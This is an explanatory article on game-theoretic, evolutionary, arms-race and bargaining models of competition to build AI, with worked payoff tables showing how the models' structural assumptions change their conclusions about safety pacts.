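# Ensembles of structurally different AI race models

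## What an AI race model contains and how two models can differ

An AI race model is a small mathematical account of rivals, usually companies or states, who compete to build powerful artificial intelligence and can go faster by taking less care over safety. Researchers use such models to study how much danger the rivals will accept, and what a treaty, a law or better knowledge of one another would change. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented one of the earliest. Economists, security analysts and evolutionary game theorists have added many since, and the models differ in who moves when, what the loser gets, how disaster happens and how the players reason. An ensemble is a set of models that researchers run on the same question to compare or combine the answers. In an ensemble of structurally different race models, the members differ in these basic assumptions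 as well as in their numerical values.

Suppose two analysts, one at a foreign ministry and one at a university, want to know whether a pact between two countries to slow down would hold. The ministry analyst models the countries as choosing once, at the start, between a careful pace and a hasty one. Haste improves a country's chance of finishing first but exposes both countries to a disaster. After varying every number in the model, the analyst concludes that the pact can hold if the disaster is bad enough, because neither country then gains by cheating. The university analyst models a race already under way, in which each country expects the other to deploy its system if it holds back. The disaster would hurt both countries equally whoever caused it, so each country expects the same loss from it whether it deploys or waits, and the size of that loss doesn't affect its choice. This analyst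 also varies every number, and concludes that no disaster, however large, would make the pact hold.

Published models differ in much this way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that mutual restraint becomes stable once the shared cost of disaster outweighs the gain from accelerating. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, found that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to deploy. Better estimates of the numbers would not resolve this difference, which Tan attributes to timing: Abraham and colleagues model a choice that countries make before the race, while Tan models one that they make during it.

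### The parts of a race model

Every race model needs players, actions, an order of moves, information, payoffs, a source of disaster and a solution concept, which is the rule used to predict how the players behave. Modellers have specified each of these in more than one way.

The players in Abraham and colleagues' model are two countries, so it can't be used to study how adding a competitor changes the danger. Armstrong and colleagues allow any number of development teams, and they find that an additional team usually increases the danger.

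Actions can be graded or all-or-nothing. A team in Armstrong and colleagues' model picks a level of safety between 0, no precautions, and 1, total safety. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve a state's own interest. Each state in their model can either pause, with full safety, or race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe.

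Models can also differ in the order of moves. In the basic version of Abraham and colleagues' model, both countries choose once, at the same time. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms advance their technology at a fixed speed, and each decides only when to stop for good. The firms watch each other, so one can stop in response to the other's stopping, which cannot happen when both choose at once.

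"Information" can refer to different things in different models. Armstrong and colleagues vary whether teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Fudenberg and Koh vary whether a firm learns immediately or after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Both papers study transparency in some sense, so readers could easily mistake their results for answers to the same question.

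The models' payoffs differ most in what the loser receives. In Tan's winner-takes-all model, the loser gets roughly nothing. Abraham and colleagues give the runner-up a positive payoff, since a country can adopt the technology after a rival has built it. Armstrong and colleagues use a single number, enmity, for how much a team loses when a rival succeeds safely in its place. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the enmity if a rival succeeds safely.

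AI race models differ in what triggers a disaster and whom it harms. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger comes from advancing, so it ends when both firms have stopped. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months later by the same economists, ties the danger to how far the leading firm's capability exceeds a slowly rising safety threshold, so a firm that pauses too late remains at risk until safety catches up. In both papers, a disaster ends every firm's profits, but in the repeated race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a failure wipes out only the earnings of the company that took the risks.

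Most of these models use Nash equilibrium, or a refinement of it, as their solution concept. In evolutionary models, players instead follow simple rules, and rules with higher payoffs become more common. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used an evolutionary model with a small set of strategies that respond to circumstances to reproduce how human participants behaved in a laboratory race. The participants reacted to their opponent's last move and to whether they were ahead or behind.

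### Nash equilibrium, two games and a tie-breaker

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Roussel and colleagues explain it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than apart. The table below adds numbers to their example, with your payoff first and your friend's second.

| | Friend goes to North Street | Friend goes to South Street |
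|---|---|---|
| **You go to North Street** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **You go to South Street** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If you are both at North Street, leaving would lower your payoff from 3 to 0, and your friend's would fall from 2 to 1 if they left instead. Neither of you has a reason to leave, so this is an equilibrium. Both being at South Street is another. The definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which of the two will happen, and this matters for races too.

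The payoff formula of Abraham and colleagues shows how the same reasoning applies to a pact. Let the country that finishes first receive 10 and the other 2. Countries that go at the same pace have equal chances. If only one accelerates, the country that keeps to the baseline pace wins one time in four. Any acceleration, by either country, costs both of them an amount *c*. With *c* = 1 the expected payoffs are these:

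| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Accelerate** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whether its rival stays at baseline (7 instead of 6) or accelerates too (5 instead of 3). Both therefore accelerate and get 5, when each could have had 6 if both had stayed at baseline. If they agreed to stay at baseline, each would have an immediate reason to break the agreement.

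Now raise the cost of disaster to *c* = 3 and leave everything else alone.

| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Accelerate** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

A country that expects its rival to stay at baseline now does best by staying there too, for a payoff of 6 rather than 5. A country that expects its rival to accelerate still does best by accelerating. Both staying at baseline and both accelerating are therefore Nash equilibria, and both countries prefer the first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each could catch a hare alone. Abraham and colleagues use the broader term "coordination game". In general, the game changes in this way when *c* rises above (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), where *A* and *B* are the payoffs for finishing first and second and *x* is the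 chance that a baseline country beats an accelerating one. In this example, the threshold is 2.

Modellers disagree about which game fits AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues cite others who think the race itself is a trust dilemma. Under Abraham and colleagues' formula, which game applies depends on the size of *c*.

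When a stag hunt has two equilibria, something has to break the tie. One candidate is risk dominance. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against an opponent who is equally likely to choose either. For the stag hunt above, the sums are short:

| Your choice | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
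| **Baseline** | 6 | 1 | 3.5 |
| **Accelerate** | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Accelerating is risk-dominant, even though both countries would be better off at baseline. Baseline becomes risk-dominant only when *c* is more than twice the earlier threshold, here 4. At *c* = 5, for example, baseline has an average payoff of 2.5 and accelerating has 2. For any cost between 2 and 4, the pact is a Nash equilibrium but isn't risk-dominant, so two analysts who agree about every number in the table will get different answers if one checks for Nash equilibrium and the other for risk dominance.

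### Uncertain numbers and uncertain structure

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right numbers to put into a given model. Structural uncertainty means not knowing which players, moves, timing, payoffs, information or rule of behaviour the model should have. *Climate nonlinearities* (Cael, 2022) makes the same distinction in climate science, between uncertainty about the numbers that go into the equations and uncertainty about which equations to use.

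The usual way to deal with uncertain numbers is sensitivity analysis, varying a model's inputs to see how much its output changes. Moving *c* from 1 to 3 to 5 was a small example, and it turned one game into another. But varying parameters only tests different values of the quantities the modeller included. The basic model contains a single moment of choice, so a country cannot watch its rival for a year and then respond, whatever the values of *c*, *x*, *A* and *B*.

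Abraham and colleagues list eleven assumptions that later work could change, and the list mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. A parameter sweep could cover the case where second place has a higher payoff than first just by setting *B* larger than *A*. Letting countries move in turn, giving them private information, or including more than two of them would each require a new model.

It is not always obvious whether a change to a model is structural or only changes its parameter values. Roussel and colleagues report two outcomes that they do not find in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In one, both states would pause if each could rely on the other. In the other, the leader pauses and the laggard races. They attribute these outcomes to two changes: an all-or-nothing choice between pausing and racing, and a harm from catastrophe, *C*, that can exceed the value of winning. The all-or-nothing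 choice is structural, since no setting of Armstrong and colleagues' parameters removes the intermediate levels of safety. The larger harm may be only a change in parameter values. Suppose that a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*. Adding *C* to each payoff and dividing the result by 1 + *C* does not change what a player who maximises expected payoff will do. The win is still worth 1, the catastrophe is worth 0, and the loss is worth 1 − *W*/(1 + *C*). Those are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs with enmity set to *W*/(1 + *C*), so a sweep over enmity would have found them.

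A modeller can also treat structure much like a numerical parameter by adding a switch that selects one of several versions of the model. Cael did this with six versions of a simple equation for global temperature, fitting them to the temperature record from 1850 to 2020. The best-fitting version received 45 per cent of the probability, and the other five shared the rest. In one emissions scenario, the spread of projected temperatures for 2100 was about three times as wide across all six versions as within the best one. The ratio may differ for AI races, which have no comparable record to fit. The method also covers only the versions that the modeller has written.

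### Where ensembles came from

Climate science has the largest ensembles. *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science* (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments with the same inputs so that scientists can see where the models agree and differ. More than 30 centres are expected to take part in the current phase, and the results feed into the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Climate scientists also build ensembles by varying the parameters of a single model. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), these ensembles sample uncertain parameters within a fixed structure, while multi-model ensembles sample structural differences, though only partially.

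Forecasters combine models mainly to improve accuracy. Errors in opposite directions offset each other, so the squared error of an averaged forecast is never greater than the average squared error of the individual forecasts. But forecasters need outcomes to score the forecasts against before they can learn which ones to weight more heavily.

Race models are closer to a third tradition, developed at RAND, the American policy research institute, for problems where such scoring is impossible. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, written for the US Army about combat simulations, Bankes (1992) pointed out that nobody can stage a world war several times to check a simulation. Bankes argued that when experiments cannot show any model to be correct, analysts should not draw conclusions from a single model without examining alternatives. Bankes proposed replacing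 a single enormous simulation with an ensemble of smaller models, each built for a particular question, because the structure of any one model makes some questions easy to ask and others practically impossible.

A run of such a model is an experiment on assumptions, and the analyst looks for conclusions that hold in every plausible model. The analyst cannot try every model, so has to choose which ones to run. But Bankes also thought that one well-chosen model, if it is plausible, can be enough to overturn an argument that had passed for common sense.

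## Contest and evolutionary models of an AI race

In a contest model, rivals compete for a prize, and each decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. In an evolutionary model, teams copy what has worked well for others instead of calculating this trade-off. Both kinds of model describe trading safety for speed, and a few lines of algebra are enough to derive the main results of the best-known model of each kind.

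### A contest scored by capability minus safety

In the contest model of Armstrong and colleagues, *n* teams race to build the first AI. Each team draws a capability at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 per cent. The losers' safety levels have no effect, since the losers never finish a system.

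The maximum capability, μ, determines how much a team can improve its chance of winning by being reckless. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. When μ is 10, the gap between two teams' capabilities is usually larger than 1, so the more capable team usually wins however careless its rival is. When μ is 0.1, a team that cuts safety by 0.1 beats any rival that does not match the cut. As μ approaches 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

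The enmity *e* runs from 0 to 1. A team values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e* and a disaster at 0, so at *e* = 1 it considers the two equally bad.

In economics, a contest success function is a formula that converts rivals' efforts or performance into their chances of winning. The one here is as decisive as possible, because the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Other contest models use a smooth logistic curve, so a slightly better team is only slightly more likely to win.

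### What the teams know about each other

In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to this position, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams face the same problem, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth the safety level times *e*, because a rival's victory harms the team only if the rival's AI works. The team therefore gains ε × safety × *e*/μ from the cut. It also loses ε/*n*, because disaster becomes more likely in the races it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives a safety level of μ/(*en*), or full safety if that figure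 exceeds 1.

A team that knows its own capability *x*, but not its rivals', can choose its safety level based on *x*. Weak teams rarely win, so they lose little by being reckless. Suppose each of two teams sets its safety at a fraction *k* of its capability, which makes its score (1 − *k*)*x*. By cutting its safety by ε, a team can overtake a rival that is more capable by up to ε/(1 − *k*), and the chance that the rival falls in that range is ε/((1 − *k*)μ). Beating such a rival gains the team *kxe*. The expected loss from the cut is ε times the probability that the team would have won anyway, *x*/μ. The expected gain and loss are equal when *ke* = 1 − *k*, so *k* is 1/(1 + *e*). For *n* teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). The most capable team always wins, and its capability averages *n*μ/(*n* + 1).

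If everyone's capability is public, only the top two teams and the gap between them, Δ, matter. To overtake the leader, the runner-up has to set its safety level Δ below the leader's, so its expected payoff from overtaking is the leader's safety minus Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is the leader's safety times (1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when the leader's safety is Δ/*e*. A more careful leader would lose the race, so the leader settles at Δ/*e*, or at full safety if the gap is wide enough.

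Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives the risk of disaster:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ ≥ *en* |
| Its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)), if μ ≤ *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) if μ > *e* |

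For two teams, two sets of values are enough to show how the results depend on the numbers:

| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The risk of disaster is lowest without information in both rows, and Armstrong and colleagues find that this is always so, though the risk isn't always zero. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, for example, it is 0.5. Making capabilities public raises the risk from 0.33 to 0.42 in the first row and lowers it from 0.56 to 0.42 in the second.

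From the first row to the second, μ and *e* both halve. Under public information, the gaps between teams are half as wide, but the runner-up also minds losing half as much, so the leader can be as careful as before. Under private information, more capable teams are also more careful. This squeezes the scores together, so a team can overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety. The squeeze does not shrink in proportion to enmity, so the teams become less careful when capabilities shrink. If μ stays at twice *e*, the ranking changes when *e* is just under 0.8.

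Two analysts could therefore use the same model, with the same players, moves, payoffs and solution concept, and still disagree about whether openness adds danger. A sensitivity analysis over μ and *e* would reveal the reversal. But varying these parameters doesn't make private information public, so Armstrong and colleagues had to solve the model separately for each state of knowledge to compare them.

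The number of teams has a similar exception. Additional teams never make the race safer when teams have no information or full information, but they can when information is private. With private information and enmity *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent at μ = 1, but lowers it from 3 to 1.3 per cent at μ = 5. More teams can lower the risk because only weak teams take risks when capabilities are private, and the best team is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

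### Adding a budget and a market

Contest models of AI descend from economists' models of patent races, in which firms compete to invent something first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) traces that line back to 1979 and builds on both Armstrong and colleagues' model and a newer one that gives more attention to the market. The newer model, from Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), replaces the random draw of capability with a budget. Firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides its budget between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

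In the market model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms moves the whole industry towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to be catastrophic. Armstrong and colleagues usually find the same effect from adding teams, but it can reverse because each new team in their model also brings a new draw of capability. In the market model, fragmentation affects only how firms use the existing resources.

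Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain by achieving AGI and above which firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving it is negative. In an account published by the University of Chicago's policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so if others are racing anyway, it may as well join and hope to win. Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot produce this result for any values of *n*, μ and *e*. Some team always builds the AI in that model, so it has no payoff for a world without the AI against which to compare the teams' payoffs.

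More resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical market size. With few firms, according to UChicago Harris, more resources can improve safety because developers can then spend on precautions as well as capability. Above the critical size, more resources increase the risk. A study of limits on computing power could therefore find that the limits raise or lower the risk, depending on how many firms it assumed.

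Commitment matters in this model too. If one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down as well, and all the firms can end up better off. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cannot do this because they choose their safety levels simultaneously.

### Teams that copy success

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of teams, 100 in most calculations, that race in pairs. A race takes *W* development rounds at speed 1. In each round, a team acts safely or unsafely. A safe team bears a cost for its precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team avoids this cost and moves at speed *s* > 1, so it needs only *W*/*s* rounds. The two teams divide a benefit *b* in every round, in proportion to their speeds. The first team to finish wins a prize *B*, which the teams share if they finish together.

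A team that is always unsafe has a probability *p*ᵣ of suffering a setback and losing everything it has earned. In each round, someone may also discover its unsafe conduct, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

Each team follows one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which starts safe and then copies the rival's previous move. From time to time, a team compares its average payoff with another team's and may switch to that team's strategy. The probability of switching is 50 per cent when their payoffs are equal and approaches 100 per cent as the other team's advantage grows. Teams also try strategies at random, but so rarely that the new strategy has either died out or taken over before the next trial begins. The whole population therefore uses the same strategy nearly all the time, and the model predicts the share of time it spends in each of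 these uniform states.

This imitation process favours risk-dominant strategies, even though no team in the model reasons about risk dominance. As a new strategy spreads from one team to 99, its users meet every possible mixture of opponents, and over the whole takeover they face each type about equally often. So in a large population, the strategy that does better against an opponent equally likely to be of either type is more likely to displace the other.

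### Three zones

The thresholds are easiest to derive when the prize is so large that the income from each round hardly matters. Han and colleagues call this the early regime, because it describes races that could end soon. In their main example, the prize is 10,000, the benefit per round is 4 and the race takes 100 rounds, so the prize averages 100 per round.

Two safe teams finish together after *W* rounds and share the prize, so each earns *B*/(2*W*) per round, which serves as the unit here. Two unsafe teams also share the prize, but they finish *s* times sooner, so each earns *s* per round if it avoids a setback. An unsafe team that races a safe one takes the whole prize, which doubles its earnings to 2*s* and leaves the safe team with nothing.

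| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | 2*s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) | *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ) |

A population of safe teams earns more than a population of unsafe ones when 1 > *s*(1 − *p*ᵣ), or equivalently *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/*s*. Safety is risk-dominant when the top row adds up to more than the bottom row, which requires 1 > 3*s*(1 − *p*ᵣ), or *p*ᵣ > 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the thresholds for *p*ᵣ are 0.33 and 0.78.

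Han and colleagues divide races into three zones by the risk of a setback. In the compliance zone, where the risk is above 0.78, teams earn more if all of them are safe, and imitation makes them safe. In the innovation zone, where the risk is below 0.33, teams earn more if all of them are unsafe, and imitation makes them unsafe. In the dilemma zone between these thresholds, everyone would earn more if all teams were safe, but unsafe conduct spreads. The dilemma is a prisoner's dilemma up to a risk of 0.67 and a stag hunt from there to 0.78. In the stag hunt, mutual safety is a Nash equilibrium but not the risk-dominant one.

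The conditional strategy doesn't change either threshold, because by the time a conditionally safe team reacts to an unsafe rival, the rival is already ahead and wins the prize. Larger races raise the upper threshold, because a bigger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, and that team wins. With five teams, the upper threshold rises to 0.94 while the lower one stays at 0.33.

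The innovation zone depends on the model's assumption that payoffs are averaged per round, so that a prize won in two-thirds of the time counts for one and a half times as much. If the prize had the same value whenever it arrived, two safe teams would each get half of it, and two unsafe teams would each get half of it multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. Universal safety would then be better at any risk above zero. The innovation zone would disappear, and the dilemma zone would run from 0 to 0.67 whatever the speed advantage. Averaging per round makes sense for companies that go straight from one race to the next, but it is harder to defend for a race that happens once, unless early arrival is valuable in itself.

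### When the prize is far away

In the late regime, the race is so long that the income from each round outweighs the prize. If the prize of 10,000 takes a million rounds to win, it is worth only 0.01 per round, compared with a benefit of 4 per round. The same three zones appear, but the conflict in the dilemma zone is reversed.

In one example, the benefit is 4, the safety cost is 1, the setback risk is 0.25, and an unsafe team has an even chance of being exposed in each round. Two safe teams earn 1 each per round, which is half the benefit minus the safety cost. Two unsafe teams average 1.5 each before setbacks and 1.125 after them, slightly more than two safe teams earn. Safe conduct still spreads because a safe team averages 1.8 against an unsafe team, which averages 0.9. The safe team takes the whole market in any round when its unsafe rival is exposed.

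Han and colleagues conclude that in this part of the late regime, social welfare, which they define as the teams' average payoff, would improve if teams took more risks. This measure excludes harm to anyone outside the race, so the conclusion holds only for technologies whose failures hurt no one else.

They also tried a version in which a setback takes part or all of a safe rival's earnings too. In the early regime this changes neither threshold, because a safe team that races an unsafe one wins no prize, so it has almost nothing to lose. In the late regime it makes unsafe conduct more common, because a safe team can now lose earnings to its rival's setbacks while still paying for its own precautions. The damage cannot exceed what the teams have won in either regime, so the model describes failed products better than a catastrophe that leaves everyone worse off than before the race.

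In practice, it is hard to know which zone a real race is in. Han (2023) points out in *Evolutionary game theory* that data on the risks and gains of cutting corners usually don't exist while a technology is young. A regulator who punishes all unsafe conduct would help in the early dilemma zone but, by the model's measure, do harm in the innovation zone.

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a rule that works without this knowledge. They added a step before the race in which two teams can agree to be safe. The punishment, a loss of speed, applies only to teams that agree and then break the agreement. In races with a near prize, this rule did not suppress useful risk-taking, and it produced more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone. Varying the original model's parameters could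 not have revealed this, because teams in that model could not make agreements.

### Who races whom

In the basic model, any team can race and imitate any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) puts the teams on networks, where each team races and imitates only its neighbours. It leaves out the conditional strategy and compares teams that are always safe with teams that are always unsafe.

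The results hardly changed on a square grid, where every team has four neighbours. They differed greatly on scale-free networks, where most teams have a few links and a small number of hubs have a great many. These networks also averaged four links per team, so the difference came from how unequally the links were distributed. Unsafe conduct became much less common in the early dilemma zone, though it did not disappear. In the late regime, the networks encouraged risk-taking where it raised the average payoff, and sometimes where it lowered that payoff.

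The likely reason is that a hub's neighbours copy it and then become its opponents. With a speed advantage of 1.5 and a setback risk of 0.5, a safe hub with safe neighbours earns 1 from each race, while an unsafe hub with unsafe neighbours earns 0.75. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested the influence of hubs by making some teams permanently safe, beginning with the best connected. In the late regime, making just one team out of a thousand permanently safe, the one at the largest hub, made the whole population safe in most runs.

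These results all depend on adding up a team's payoffs across its races, so that a company with fifty rivals can win fifty prizes. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each team's total by its number of links, the scale-free networks behaved almost like the grid. Unequal networks therefore help mainly because hubs earn more, which makes other teams more likely to copy them. This setup may suit an industry of many firms selling many products, but a few leading laboratories that all compete with one another are closer to the fully connected case, which has no hubs.

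### What each family leaves out

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once, so it cannot slow down because a rival has, or punish a rival later for breaking a promise. The race also cannot stop without a winner. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium, but their model does not include such agreements. They also leave out enmity above 1, which would describe a team that prefers disaster to a rival's success. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues add a comparison with a world in which nobody builds AGI, and they consider what a binding commitment would do.

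The evolutionary model can describe habits and retaliation, but its teams have no foresight. They copy what has worked in the past without considering what a rival knows or how it will respond, so the contest model's question about private and public information doesn't arise. Imitation also requires others to copy and past results to learn from. Two governments in a single race have few others to copy, and a race that ends in catastrophe may leave nobody to learn from it. The model's three strategies also ignore who is ahead, although in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* people's choices depended partly on that.

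Both models also treat the rivals only as developers, so a country cannot threaten a competitor, sabotage its work or pay it to stop.

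## Arms-race and bargaining models of AI competition

Arms-race models describe rivals that build up strength in response to each other. In bargaining models, rivals can also threaten, attack or pay each other, and they fight only when they cannot find a deal that both will keep. Both kinds of model come from the study of war, so the players are usually states rather than companies.

### Richardson's equations

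Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, devised the classic arms-race model and tested it on military spending before the First World War. PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson*, a post from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, explains the idea in words: each country arms in response to the other side's level of arms, and the burden of its own arms holds it back. If *M* and *N* are the two countries' levels of arms, the equations are:

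d*M*/d*t* = *kN* − *aM* + *g*

d*N*/d*t* = *lM* − *bN* + *h*

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two arsenals grow. The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other, while *a* and *b* measure how much its own arms burden it. *g* and *h* stand for grievances that would make a country arm even if its rival had no weapons.

If the rival's level stayed at *N*, the first country would settle at (*kN* + *g*)/*a*. Each extra unit in the rival's arsenal therefore adds *k*/*a* units to the first country's, and the rival responds to each of those with *l*/*b* units. The race is stable when *ab* > *kl*, because each round of reactions is then smaller than the one before. If *ab* ≤ *kl* and the countries have grievances, both arsenals grow without limit.

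For two identical countries with *a* = 2 and *g* = 1, arms settle at 1/(2 − *k*). They settle at 1 when *k* is 1, at 2 when *k* is 1.5 and at 10 when *k* is 1.9, but they never settle when *k* is 2.

PRIO cites some evidence that models of this kind describe military spending by India and Pakistan well. In an AI version, *M* and *N* could be spending on computing power. But the equations don't include a finishing line, a prize or accidents. Stafford and Trager (2022) also point out in *The IAEA Solution* that an extra warship matters less to a country that already has a hundred. They expect AI rivals to have less reason to slow down, because AI research covers its own costs along the way and may bring one very large gain at the end.

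Richardson's equations also lack a solution concept. The countries follow a fixed rule and never consider what they want or what the rival will do next. An analyst can't predict a treaty's effects from the equations alone, because the treaty might change *k* and *l*. Strategic games instead derive the countries' reactions from their payoffs.

### The RAND model, once and over time

The model of Abraham and colleagues, published by RAND, is a strategic game of this kind. A country's expected payoffs are:

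| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | (*A* + *B*)/2 | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c* |

As before, *A* and *B* are the payoffs for finishing first and second, *x* is a baseline country's chance of beating an accelerating one, and *c* is the shared cost of acceleration. Against a rival at baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That increase is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), so the prisoner's dilemma ends once *c* exceeds this amount.

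But if the rival accelerates, both countries will bear *c* whatever the first country does, so accelerating brings it the same gain with no further loss. Mutual acceleration therefore remains an equilibrium no matter how large *c* is.

This result depends on *c* being the same whether one country accelerates or both do, an assumption that Abraham and colleagues say future work could change. Let *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, as in the earlier example, and suppose that acceleration costs each country 1 if one of them accelerates and 4 if both do:

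| | Rival keeps to baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Accelerate** | 7, 3 | 2, 2 |

This is a game of chicken, in which each country wants to accelerate if the other holds back and to hold back if the other accelerates. No positive value of *c* produces this game in the original model, so a parameter sweep would miss it.

In each round of the multi-round version, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*. When it doesn't arrive, the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress and play again. Each receives *C* if both keep to baseline and *D* if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it receives *F* and its rival receives *E*. Once AGI arrives, the countries receive the payoffs in the general table and the game ends.

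Suppose first that each country must choose one pace and keep to it. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium when

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*) < *C* − *F*.

With *c* back at 1 in all cases, the second bracket equals 1, so *C* must be larger than *F*. That means the slow pace must bring higher returns than the fast one even before AGI arrives. If *C* is 1 and *F* is 1.5, restraint fails however long the race is likely to last.

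Now let the countries respond to each other. Both keep to baseline until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. A country loses by breaking the pact when

*c* + (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × (*C* − *D*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

With *D* = 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the pact holds whenever *p* is above 0.5. At *p* = 0.9, for example, the left side is 5.5 and the right side is 1.1. So the same payoffs that rule out a pact between countries that cannot change course support one between countries that can, provided AGI probably won't arrive in the next round. The countries must also be able to detect a breach, and they must not know which round will be the last. If they knew, both would accelerate in that round, which would remove the reason for restraint in the round before it, and so on back to the start.

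*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, models competition between the United States and China as a sequence of games. In the first, played once, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging the other. Later games add "wonder weapons" (which a breakthrough might make possible), repeated play and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition more intense and less stable. The last extension adds dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems, and these could make it worthwhile for the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

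Repetition therefore helps restraint in one RAND model and harms it in another. Such a difference can depend on what a betrayal does to its victim. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeating the game doesn't help them, because a grim trigger works only if the victim of a betrayal can still retaliate, and a dead gunslinger can't.

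### Deals that both sides prefer to war

Fearon asked why states fight when war is costly to both and they could have agreed on the same outcome without it. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost A *c*ᴬ and B *c*ᴮ. War is worth *p* − *c*ᴬ to A, so A prefers any larger share to fighting. War is worth 1 − *p* − *c*ᴮ to B, so B would rather let A have any share below *p* + *c*ᴮ than fight. Both states therefore prefer a peaceful division to war if A's share is between *p* − *c*ᴬ and *p* + *c*ᴮ, a range as wide as their combined costs.

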